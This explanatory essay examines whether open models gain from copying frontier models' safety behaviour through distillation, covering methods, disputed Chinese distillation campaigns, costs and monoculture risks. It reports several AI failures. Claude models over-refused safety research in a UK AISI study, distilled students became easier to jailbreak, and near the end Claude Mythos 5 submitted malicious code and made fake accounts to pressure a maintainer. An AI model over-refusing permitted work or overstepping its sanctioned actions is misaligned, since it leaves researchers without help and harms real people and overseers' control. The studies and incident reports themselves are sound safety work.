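# Whether open models benefit from inheriting the safety behaviour of frontier models

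## How open models come to learn from frontier models

An open-weight language model, or open model, is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Most frontier models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Many open models have learned partly from frontier models through distillation, in which developers collect answers from a stronger model (the teacher) and train a weaker one (the student) on them. Besides skills, the student may pick up the teacher's way of refusing dangerous requests, its habits of honesty and some of its character, whether or not the student's developer wanted them.

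### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding to requests. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to respond to requests consistently.

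Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because its developers published the data and code along with the weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days. The whole run would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices.

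Those nine days covered three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 2.25 million example answers. In preference tuning, it was trained to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and earned a reward when they passed a check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. Another model's text can enter at any of these steps or earlier, since the Olmo team deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of base training. It enters most directly in supervised fine-tuning, because the model copies whole answers there.

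### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form is to train on the teacher's answers. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, keeps the replies, and has the student predict them token by token. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. The loss is low when the student would probably have written what the teacher wrote. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the method works on a closed model. This is what most people today mean by distillation. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, argues in his essay *How much does distillation really matter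 for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, that "synthetic data" would describe it better.

The word originally meant something narrower. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network on "soft targets", the whole spread of probabilities that a large network gives to the possible answers. For a language model this means matching the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers* (2019) also uses as its distillation loss:

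$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. Suppose that after a dangerous request the teacher gives 0.9 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to one that opens a helpful reply, while the student gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37, and training moves the student towards the teacher's 0.9. A single sampled answer would have included only one of the two openings. Matching probabilities therefore takes far fewer examples than training on samples with cross-entropy, although with very many samples both lead to the same result, because the average cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change.

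Hinton and colleagues also raised the "temperature", a number that the network's raw scores are divided by before they are converted into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the student can learn how the teacher ranks the answers below its top choice.

A student that practises only on the teacher's text has a problem later on. In use it must continue its own text, mistakes included, and it has never practised that. Thinking Machines Lab, in *On-Policy Distillation*, likens this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions in which a novice ends up. On-policy distillation has the student write and the teacher score each token. The usual objective swaps the two models in the KL divergence and averages over the student's own writing:

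$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta} \sum_{t} \left[ \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The student lowers this sum by avoiding tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the teacher's log-probabilities as a reward on every token, which gives the student much more guidance than a single score for a finished answer. But Jin, Min and colleagues explain in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that lowering the sum also draws the student toward the teacher's most probable outputs, so its answers become less varied.

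An early experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used one copy of a language model to teach another. The teacher, tuned on school mathematics problems, solved 20.5 per cent of the test. The untuned student started at 14.4 per cent and finished above its teacher, doing best when it learned from its own attempts. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on three Chinese open models, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, as signs of a common shift towards this method. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers versions with several teachers and versions for agents, which are models that act over many steps.

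The choice of training method could matter for safety. A careful teacher's transcripts seldom contain the first half of a dangerous answer, so a student trained on them gets little practice in stopping partway through one. In on-policy training, the teacher scores the student's own tokens, including those where the student goes wrong. This requires the teacher's probabilities, and Lambert notes that closed APIs do not expose what true probability matching requires. A student of a closed frontier model therefore learns mainly from that model's text. Once the student's weights are public, however, other developers can use it as a teacher with full access to its probabilities.

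### Dispositions and safeguards

The word "safety" covers two kinds of protection, and distillation affects them differently. One is a safety disposition, which is a model's settled tendency to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth or avoid causing harm. It is stored in the weights, so a model that tends to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions has that tendency on any computer that runs it.

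A system-level safeguard is protection outside a model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company protects its Claude models by running classifiers over API traffic to detect suspicious patterns of prompts and by monitoring for groups of accounts that act in concert. A student can copy refusals because they are text, but it cannot copy a classifier that blocks a reply or a team that closes an account, which at most leave gaps in the training data. Anthropic goes further and expects illicitly distilled models to lose most of the protection. The dispositions a student does copy are not permanent either, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain them.

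### An ordinary practice

Olmo 3, an American model, learned much of its reasoning from Chinese models. The answers came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B for most of the mathematics and code in its fine-tuning set, and for exercises in following exact instructions. Ettinger and colleagues generated answers for chat, safety and most other topics with DeepSeek's R1, so Olmo 3 first learned how to respond to harmful requests by imitating R1.

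The Olmo 3 team filtered these answers before training on them. It removed examples that mentioned other developers, and examples with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values in the reasoning, apparently because it expected a student model to absorb such things. The team also found that further fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model, made Olmo 3 worse. It got some benefit from those answers only by pairing them with poorer ones in preference tuning.

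Laboratories also distil their own models. Anthropic writes that frontier companies routinely distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and Ettinger and colleagues attribute the broad knowledge of the smaller Qwen3 models to distillation from Qwen's largest. Distilling other companies' models is just as old a practice. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open chatbots, both learned from output of OpenAI's GPT models, and Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites this precedent in China's defence. In *The distillation panic*, a later Interconnects essay, Lambert adds that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open ones. Lambert also reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked, during the trial between him and OpenAI, whether his company xAI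 had distilled OpenAI's technology.

The legal position is less clear than the technical one. Companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Lambert says they have hardly enforced this rule, and knows of only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent Chinese cases. Lambert also thinks most startups and research groups with modest means have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

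### The disputed campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. By its count they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Resellers supplied the access, and one of their networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from industry partners. It published totals and methods but not the logs.

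Most of the prompts targeted coding, the use of software tools and agentic reasoning (planning long tasks). DeepSeek's prompts also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic's list of targets includes no safety behaviour, so if a student model learned Claude's refusals from this traffic, that was probably a side effect.

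The US government made a broader charge in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies had drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development, "not merely a supplement". The advisory identifies Claude Fable 5 as a teacher of Kimi K3 and GPT-4o as a teacher of Kimi K2. It is not always careful with dates. It says DeepSeek distilled for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers, which Anthropic released only in September 2025. The agencies also advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so some student models may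 in future learn from deliberately spoiled text.

China rejected all the US allegations within a day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US. US agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, so the two governments largely agree about the technique. They dispute the scale of its use, the fake accounts and what the Chinese companies gained. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had already reported researchers' complaints that the claims about that model lacked evidence.

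In the essay on Anthropic's figures, Lambert concludes that distillation helps the Chinese laboratories but is not a crucial factor. Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter to a major model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, the Moonshot and MiniMax traffic would come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in an Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, and Lambert grants that this much could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But data from a teacher model is hard to use well, and some of it makes the student model worse, as the Olmo team found with Qwen3. The best models now also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which most of the computing goes into generating answers that have to come from the model being trained. The Chinese laboratories' published research shows that they do this well.

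That estimate dates from February and relies on one company's figures. Lambert said at the time that nobody knew how much other use had gone untracked. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) still thought in December that distillation plausibly has a significant influence on Chinese capabilities. The reinforcement learning argument seems the strongest part of Lambert's case because it does not depend on anyone's count of accounts.

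Both sides of this argument concern abilities, but dispositions may take much less data to teach. The fine-tuning set for the larger Olmo 3 contains about 86,000 safety prompts, under 4 per cent of the total. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, though negligible for teaching a model to reason, are nearly twice that number. A teacher model that adds little to a student's abilities could therefore still influence its dispositions a good deal.

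### How far the inheritance reaches

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Each derivative starts from a Qwen model's weights, so it inherits that model's dispositions, which its developer may then change or leave alone.

Many of the users are American companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of the trend (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They describe how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen worry about Chinese influence and write as advocates, but their material includes documents and briefings from the companies themselves.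 Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks that one of them would take six months to replace.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports findings that US companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, shows how strong the financial incentive can be. Model costs had pushed its gross margin from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June 2026, and the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*.

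Buyers may not know which models a product was built from. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, presented its Composer 2 model as its own work until outside developers noticed an internal name that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A co-founder then confirmed the origin, according to Fudan University. If Anthropic's charges against Moonshot are right, some of Claude's habits may have passed into a Chinese model and then into an American product without being labelled at any stage. The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" that would let buyers trace such a chain. Buyers could then see where a model might have inherited behaviour from, but someone would still have to test whether it had.

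### The question and four answers

People disagree about whether open models and their users are safer because these models take on the safety behaviour of frontier models. Some think they are, because a small team that could never pay for its own safety research gets refusals, honesty and restraint along with the training data. Others fear that many open models will also inherit one laboratory's mistakes and blind spots. A third group, which includes Anthropic, holds that open models gain the abilities without the safeguards, which makes dangerous skills more widely available with no added protection. Still others want frontier laboratories to share the principles and methods they use to make models safe, so that each developer can train its own model on those instead of on another model's answers.

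## The case for spreading frontier safety behaviour

The case for welcoming this inheritance rests mostly on cost. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. Making a model safe takes red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its failures), human raters, written rules of behaviour, and evaluation. Small developers cannot afford these, and developers in a hurry skip them.
2. A behaviour that was expensive to produce in a teacher is cheap to pass on to a student.
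3. Most of the harm that a model's default behaviour can prevent falls on ordinary users, who never alter the model.
4. A student that learns from no careful teacher still picks up values. They come from web text that nobody chose for the purpose, and from other models' output in that text.
5. So open models will treat most of their users better if they learn from a careful frontier model than if they do not.

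The first three premises are empirical, but the fourth also depends on judgement. Experiments can show that a model absorbs values from the web, but they can't fully settle whether those values are worse than Claude's or GPT's. The argument doesn't cover attackers who deliberately retrain a model.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone defends this view at length. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state it most clearly in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, where they want developers to build robust safety once and then reuse it in other models. Others act on the idea without arguing for it. In *EASE* (2025), for example, small models learn to reason about safety from a more capable teacher model, and use this reasoning only on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

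Other sources mention the idea in passing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noticed that Moonshot's model scored almost as well as Claude on a test of sycophancy, and wondered how much of that came from distillation. Until Anthropic's accusations in February, one forum commenter had supposed that the company was deliberately letting Chinese laboratories distil Claude to make their models safer. Rork (2026), a hobbyist who blogs with Claude as co-author, describes the view as one that people who run models at home quietly assume. In Rork's own test, however, a small model tuned to sound like Claude Opus wrote a keylogger.

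The prominent defenders of distillation support it for reasons other than safety. Lambert defends it because academics and small companies need it. LawAI, a legal research group, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models and keeping the field competitive.

### What a copy costs

Suppose a small team wants to pass a teacher model's manner on to a model with nine billion parameters. It collects 20,000 answers to ordinary prompts, with about 3 million tokens in the prompts and 18 million in the answers. Generating the answers with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B costs about $3, at $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.16 per million output tokens. One pass of fine-tuning on a rented service costs about $30.

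A frontier teacher model costs more. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. At those prices, the same answers would cost $555, or more if the model reasoned at length before each one. OpenAI's terms would also forbid this use.

The figures for the laboratory's costs are much less reliable. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), an essay on a personal website, reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 40 annotators and 33,000 to 50,000 comparisons between answers. It puts the cost of training a frontier model on human feedback at $5 million to $20 million. The essay cites no source for that range, which covers training for helpfulness as well as safety. Even so, the low end is more than 8,000 times the cost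 of copying from Sol.

The comparison makes the copy look better than it is, because the laboratory's money also pays for testing whether the training worked. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, needed 4.6 million API calls to test 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques and several other attacks. That is about 144,000 calls per model, seven times the number of answers in the example. A small team that copies a teacher's behaviour for a few hundred dollars cannot rely on the teacher's test results, because they are about a different model.

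### Do small developers need a teacher?

Evaluations of released models mostly fit the claim about scarce resources. *aiXamine* (2026) attributes a model's safety mainly to what its developer prioritised in post-training, although very small models seem to have trouble learning complex safety behaviour. Two of the three safest models in the Huawei study were open gpt-oss models from OpenAI, a rich laboratory.

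Haste is a separate problem. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a published safety evaluation, and thezvi found almost nothing about risks in the launch post for Kimi K3. Moonshot is not short of money and has told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, so it probably lacks the will to do safety work.

The premise would fail if a small team could train an equally safe model at similar cost with no help from a stronger one. Two projects come close. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, agree that human annotation and red-teaming are costly, and replace them with an automated loop that writes attacks suited to the small model, collects its replies, has automated evaluators compare them, and trains the model on the comparisons. Safety improved by 12.41 per cent with as little as one-eleventh of the data that human-supervised methods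 used. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 examples and no outside teacher, because it strengthens the model's own refusals and uses the strengthened version to correct the original.

Both methods still depend on models that someone else trained. SafeSteer requires one that can already refuse, and Saha and colleagues rely on evaluator models. Still, the methods weaken the premise, because a small developer may need a competent evaluator or a decent starting model more than a frontier teacher's answers.

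### Is safety cheap to pass on?

Shang and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their teacher was SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose makers had rewritten the risky parts of its pretraining text. They had rephrased moderately unsafe pages and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. The student, SmolLM2, was the same size and had ordinary pretraining. In the main experiment the team used on-policy distillation, so the student learned from its own continuations of the safety texts, while a second term in the loss kept up its general skills:

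$$\mathcal{L} = 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The team then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and counted how often harmful requests succeeded before and after.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After mathematics training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
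| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, distilled on SafeLM's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, distilled on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

The on-policy student kept most of its safety and did not inherit the teacher's poor general ability. The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After the mathematics training, 11.57 per cent of harmful requests succeeded on a distilled Llama model with three billion parameters, compared with 18.74 per cent on one given ordinary safety training.

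This is good evidence that safety can be reused with little effort, but not that a closed frontier model can supply it. The student that learned from SafeLM's text looked safe at first and then did slightly worse than a model with ordinary safety training, even though it had the teacher's probabilities at each token, which a student of Claude or GPT would lack. The experiment also used only one very small teacher.

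Other dispositions seem to transfer more easily than robust refusals. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, training an open model on 1,000 everyday answers with every model and company name removed was often enough to make it call itself GPT or Claude. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind researchers trace unexpected behaviours of a Gemini model to its teacher. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used ordinary science answers to pass on a teacher's readiness to avoid harming people, although refusals did not transfer consistently.

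The premise would fail if models distilled from careful teachers were consistently no safer than the same models without distillation. This is a real possibility for refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the students became less safe. The Huawei study also warns that distillation may degrade safety.

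### Do ordinary users get the defaults?

A guest who writes to Airbnb does not retrain the Qwen model that helps with the reply, so the model's defaults matter a great deal. They determine whether it flatters the guest, invents a refund policy or gives dangerous medical advice. This argument assumes that few users change the weights, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many people use open models as released and how many use altered ones.

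Companies that build products on open models often customise them first, as Airbnb did with its Qwen models before guests used them. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. A safe Qwen would therefore reach a very large number of products, most of them after further training.

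Such training can unintentionally undo safety behaviour. The Llama model with ordinary safety training had complied with only 0.55 per cent of harmful requests before it was trained on school mathematics. If most companies' adaptations did similar damage, users would seldom encounter the inherited defaults, and the premise would be true but useless. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation reduced the damage, but this advantage disappeared once a fifth of the later training data was harmful.

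### Would a student without a teacher be neutral?

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects how well aligned it is later. Models also pick up political leanings from the web. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2 per cent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. A wider audit of 37 countries found the same pattern in those where the press is less free.

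Some of this unplanned text comes from other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes calls itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, presumably because its training data included DeepSeek's output from the web. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found American values in Chinese models. Those values might have come from web text, distillation or both.

A model trained on ordinary web text seems very likely to pick up leanings from it, but that premise isn't enough to support the argument. The models with the strong lean in Chinese were themselves frontier models, so their students could inherit the web's political leanings indirectly. A developer can also choose the pretraining text instead of relying on a teacher model or uncurated text. *Alignment Pretraining* did this by adding synthetic documents to an existing mix, with little loss of general ability.

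### A law to permit distillation

In July 2026 Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, proposed a US law that would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use under copyright law, and would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. The provision on terms of service matters more here, since Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that learning from a model's outputs may not infringe copyright.

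Thompson's motive is competition with China. American developers who obey the terms of service cannot learn from Claude or GPT, so they learn from Chinese models that may already have learned from them. Thinking Machines, for instance, used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its open model Inkling. Thompson calls this distilling the distillation and would rather let Americans learn from Claude and GPT directly. Willison (2026), who recommended the proposal on 20 July, also likes that it addresses the hypocrisy of laboratories that train on unlicensed data but forbid others to train on theirs. Safety plays little part in this case for the proposal, and Thompson discusses safeguards only to ask for looser ones, because American models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in and its security team had to turn to a Chinese model.

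The proposed law would still make it legal for developers to inherit safety behaviour from frontier models. A university or start-up could train directly on a careful model's answers, without the changes a Chinese developer makes in between, and say openly where its data came from. But it would get only text, because the proposal doesn't require laboratories to reveal token probabilities.

### Free-riding

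Anthropic complains that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". The same complaint applies to safety. If a laboratory spends millions on red-teaming and its rivals copy the result for a few hundred dollars, they can undercut its prices, and it has less reason to fund red-teaming again. Eventually, laboratories might all stop funding the safety work they copy from one another.

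Part of this objection is weak. Few customers choose a model for the way it refuses to explain nerve agents, so a laboratory loses little business when a rival refuses in the same way, and it benefits if it cares about preventing harm. Nor does copying replace a safety programme at a team of five that would never have run one. According to the essay on Chinese companies, distilling does not save these companies alignment costs, because they must filter a different set of topics. That is true of politics, but a request for a nerve agent is equally dangerous in China and the United States.

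The laboratory's real loss is that the same answers also teach coding and reasoning, which it sells. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, proposes that laboratories sell training rights to verified Western and allied companies. Access would be metered and audited, could lag behind the newest models, and could leave out the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. The fees would compensate the laboratory, but they would also exclude some of the small developers who copied because they had little money.

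SafeLM made more capable models safer, even though its own general ability is too low for anyone to distil it for programming skill. This suggests a better option, in which a frontier laboratory releases a small teacher of this kind, with its weights, and keeps its commercial model closed. Developers would then have the token probabilities that made the transfer robust, and the laboratory would give away almost none of the capability it sells.

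Some companies, such as Moonshot, can afford safety work but may treat inherited refusals as a reason to skip it. Forbidding them to copy those refusals would not make them do the work. Requiring companies to publish test results for widely used models would at least show whether they had done it.

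## The case that it entrenches one laboratory's mistakes

Training open models to copy a careful frontier model can make each one safer but leave the field as a whole more fragile, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers call it a monoculture when many systems depend on the same model, data or source of values. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop. The theory comes mostly from work on algorithms that help firms decide whom to hire or lend to, and not all of it applies to language models.

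### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can do harm even without a rare shock like the crop disease, which is the familiar worry about monoculture. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an outside vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms move in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list still available.

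Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of model that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

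| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would have had if both had kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

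The loss comes from the firm that moves second. If it shares the first firm's list, it gets whoever is in second place. If it has a list of its own with a different name at the top, it gets its own first choice. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of the first and second candidates on an independent list of equal accuracy, and let $D$ be the event that this list and the first firm's list have different candidates at the top. The second firm's average gain from independence is

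$$\Pr(D) \times \mathbb{E}[a - b \mid D]$$

The gain is positive if a list's first choice is still better on average than its second when the lists disagree. The theorem also requires that the second firm does better when the first firm chooses less accurately, since a good candidate is then more likely to be left. When both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm that is good enough for both firms to adopt but not good enough to make up for the lost independence.

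The effect is often small. It is 0.2 per cent in the example above and about 4 per cent in one that Kleinberg and Raghavan give. It disappears under another standard ranking model, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm beats separate evaluators. But Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that a small, persistent loss is hard to notice because no shock draws attention to it.

Developers who choose a teacher model face similar incentives. Each does best by copying the most careful model available, regardless of how that affects the variety of models. But the hiring result depends on competition for scarce people, whereas one model giving an answer doesn't stop another from giving it. The value of an independent second opinion does carry over to language models.

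### Failing the same people everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at monoculture from the applicant's side. Someone whom one employer turns down can normally try the next, but this is no help if every employer turns down the same people. They proposed that systems with shared components, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. To test this they compared how often all the models fail a person with how often that would happen by chance:

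$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{model } i \text{ fails})}$$

A value of 1 is what chance predicts, and a higher value means that failures pile up on the same people.

In their first experiment, they trained small classifiers on credit and census records for tasks such as predicting whether someone has health insurance. Some sets of classifiers learned from the same people's records, and others learned from separate samples of the same population. Error rates were nearly identical, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown a difference, but the classifiers trained on shared data were generally more likely to fail the same people.

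Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how much image classifiers' failures overlapped. Failures overlapped less among classifiers built on CLIP than among classifiers trained from scratch on a narrow set of celebrity photographs, perhaps because CLIP had learned from much wider data. But classifiers that kept CLIP's weights fixed had more overlap than those whose CLIP weights were retrained.

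A teacher's answers are shared training data, so distillation is closer to the first experiment, although small classifiers for census tables are very different from language models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why sharing data can matter. If a model trained on a random sample gets some case wrong with probability $q$, then $k$ models trained on independent samples all get it wrong with probability $q^k$. When all $k$ learn from one sample, rerunning the training helps only if the error came from randomness in the training. If the sample contains no example of a rare kind of qualified applicant, every model may reject such people, and the developer needs more data. A teacher's consistent mistake is harder to fix, because more data from the same teacher will repeat it.

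### Ten copies of a better model

Ten perfect copies of a teacher that fails on 2 per cent of prompts all fail on the same prompts, while ten models that each fail independently on 5 per cent will almost never all fail on the same one.

| | Ten independent models | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models that fail on a prompt | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 40% | 2% |
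| Chance that a first model fails and a second misses the same error | 0.25% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 50 |

The copies are clearly better for someone who uses a single model, such as an Airbnb guest, because the average is what matters to that person. They are also better against an attacker who tries one model after another until one explains how to make a nerve agent. That attacker needs only one failure, and ten different models offer many more chances of it than ten copies do. But an attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need to search.

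The copies are worse when one model is supposed to catch another's errors. If a company has a second model review the first one's code, errors get past both eight times as often when the models are copies. The chance that all ten models fail matters to a pharmacist who gets a needless refusal and tries another model, and to a government that worries about many hospitals' systems giving the same bad advice on the same day.

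Both columns show extreme cases. Many models fail on hard prompts, whether or not they share a teacher. If all the independent models' failures fall on a tenth of prompts, where each model fails half the time, then all ten fail together on about one prompt in 10,000. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that, in real data, question difficulty can account for much of the apparent excess agreement between language models. Students also copy their teacher imperfectly. If each one independently avoids a tenth of the teacher's faults, all ten fail together on 0.7 per cent of prompts. With both changes, the copies fail together about 70 times as often as the independent models, rather than 200 billion times as often. That is still a serious difference for anyone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

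### What a laboratory could get wrong

One possible mistake is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The institute confirmed no sabotage, but it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety-relevant research. If open models copied this habit, they would hinder the small research groups that depend on them.

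A political or cultural slant is harder to identify as a mistake, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. One example is the favourable treatment of China's leaders in Claude's and GPT-4o's answers in Chinese. If several open models inherit a slant from the same teacher model, a reader who compares their answers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

The third possibility is a fault that nobody has measured. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. But the report lists as a limitation that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. A student model's developer would struggle to filter out such a fault if the teacher's developer had not found it.

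### Faults in careful teachers

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but treats the episode as a failure of both alignment and containment.

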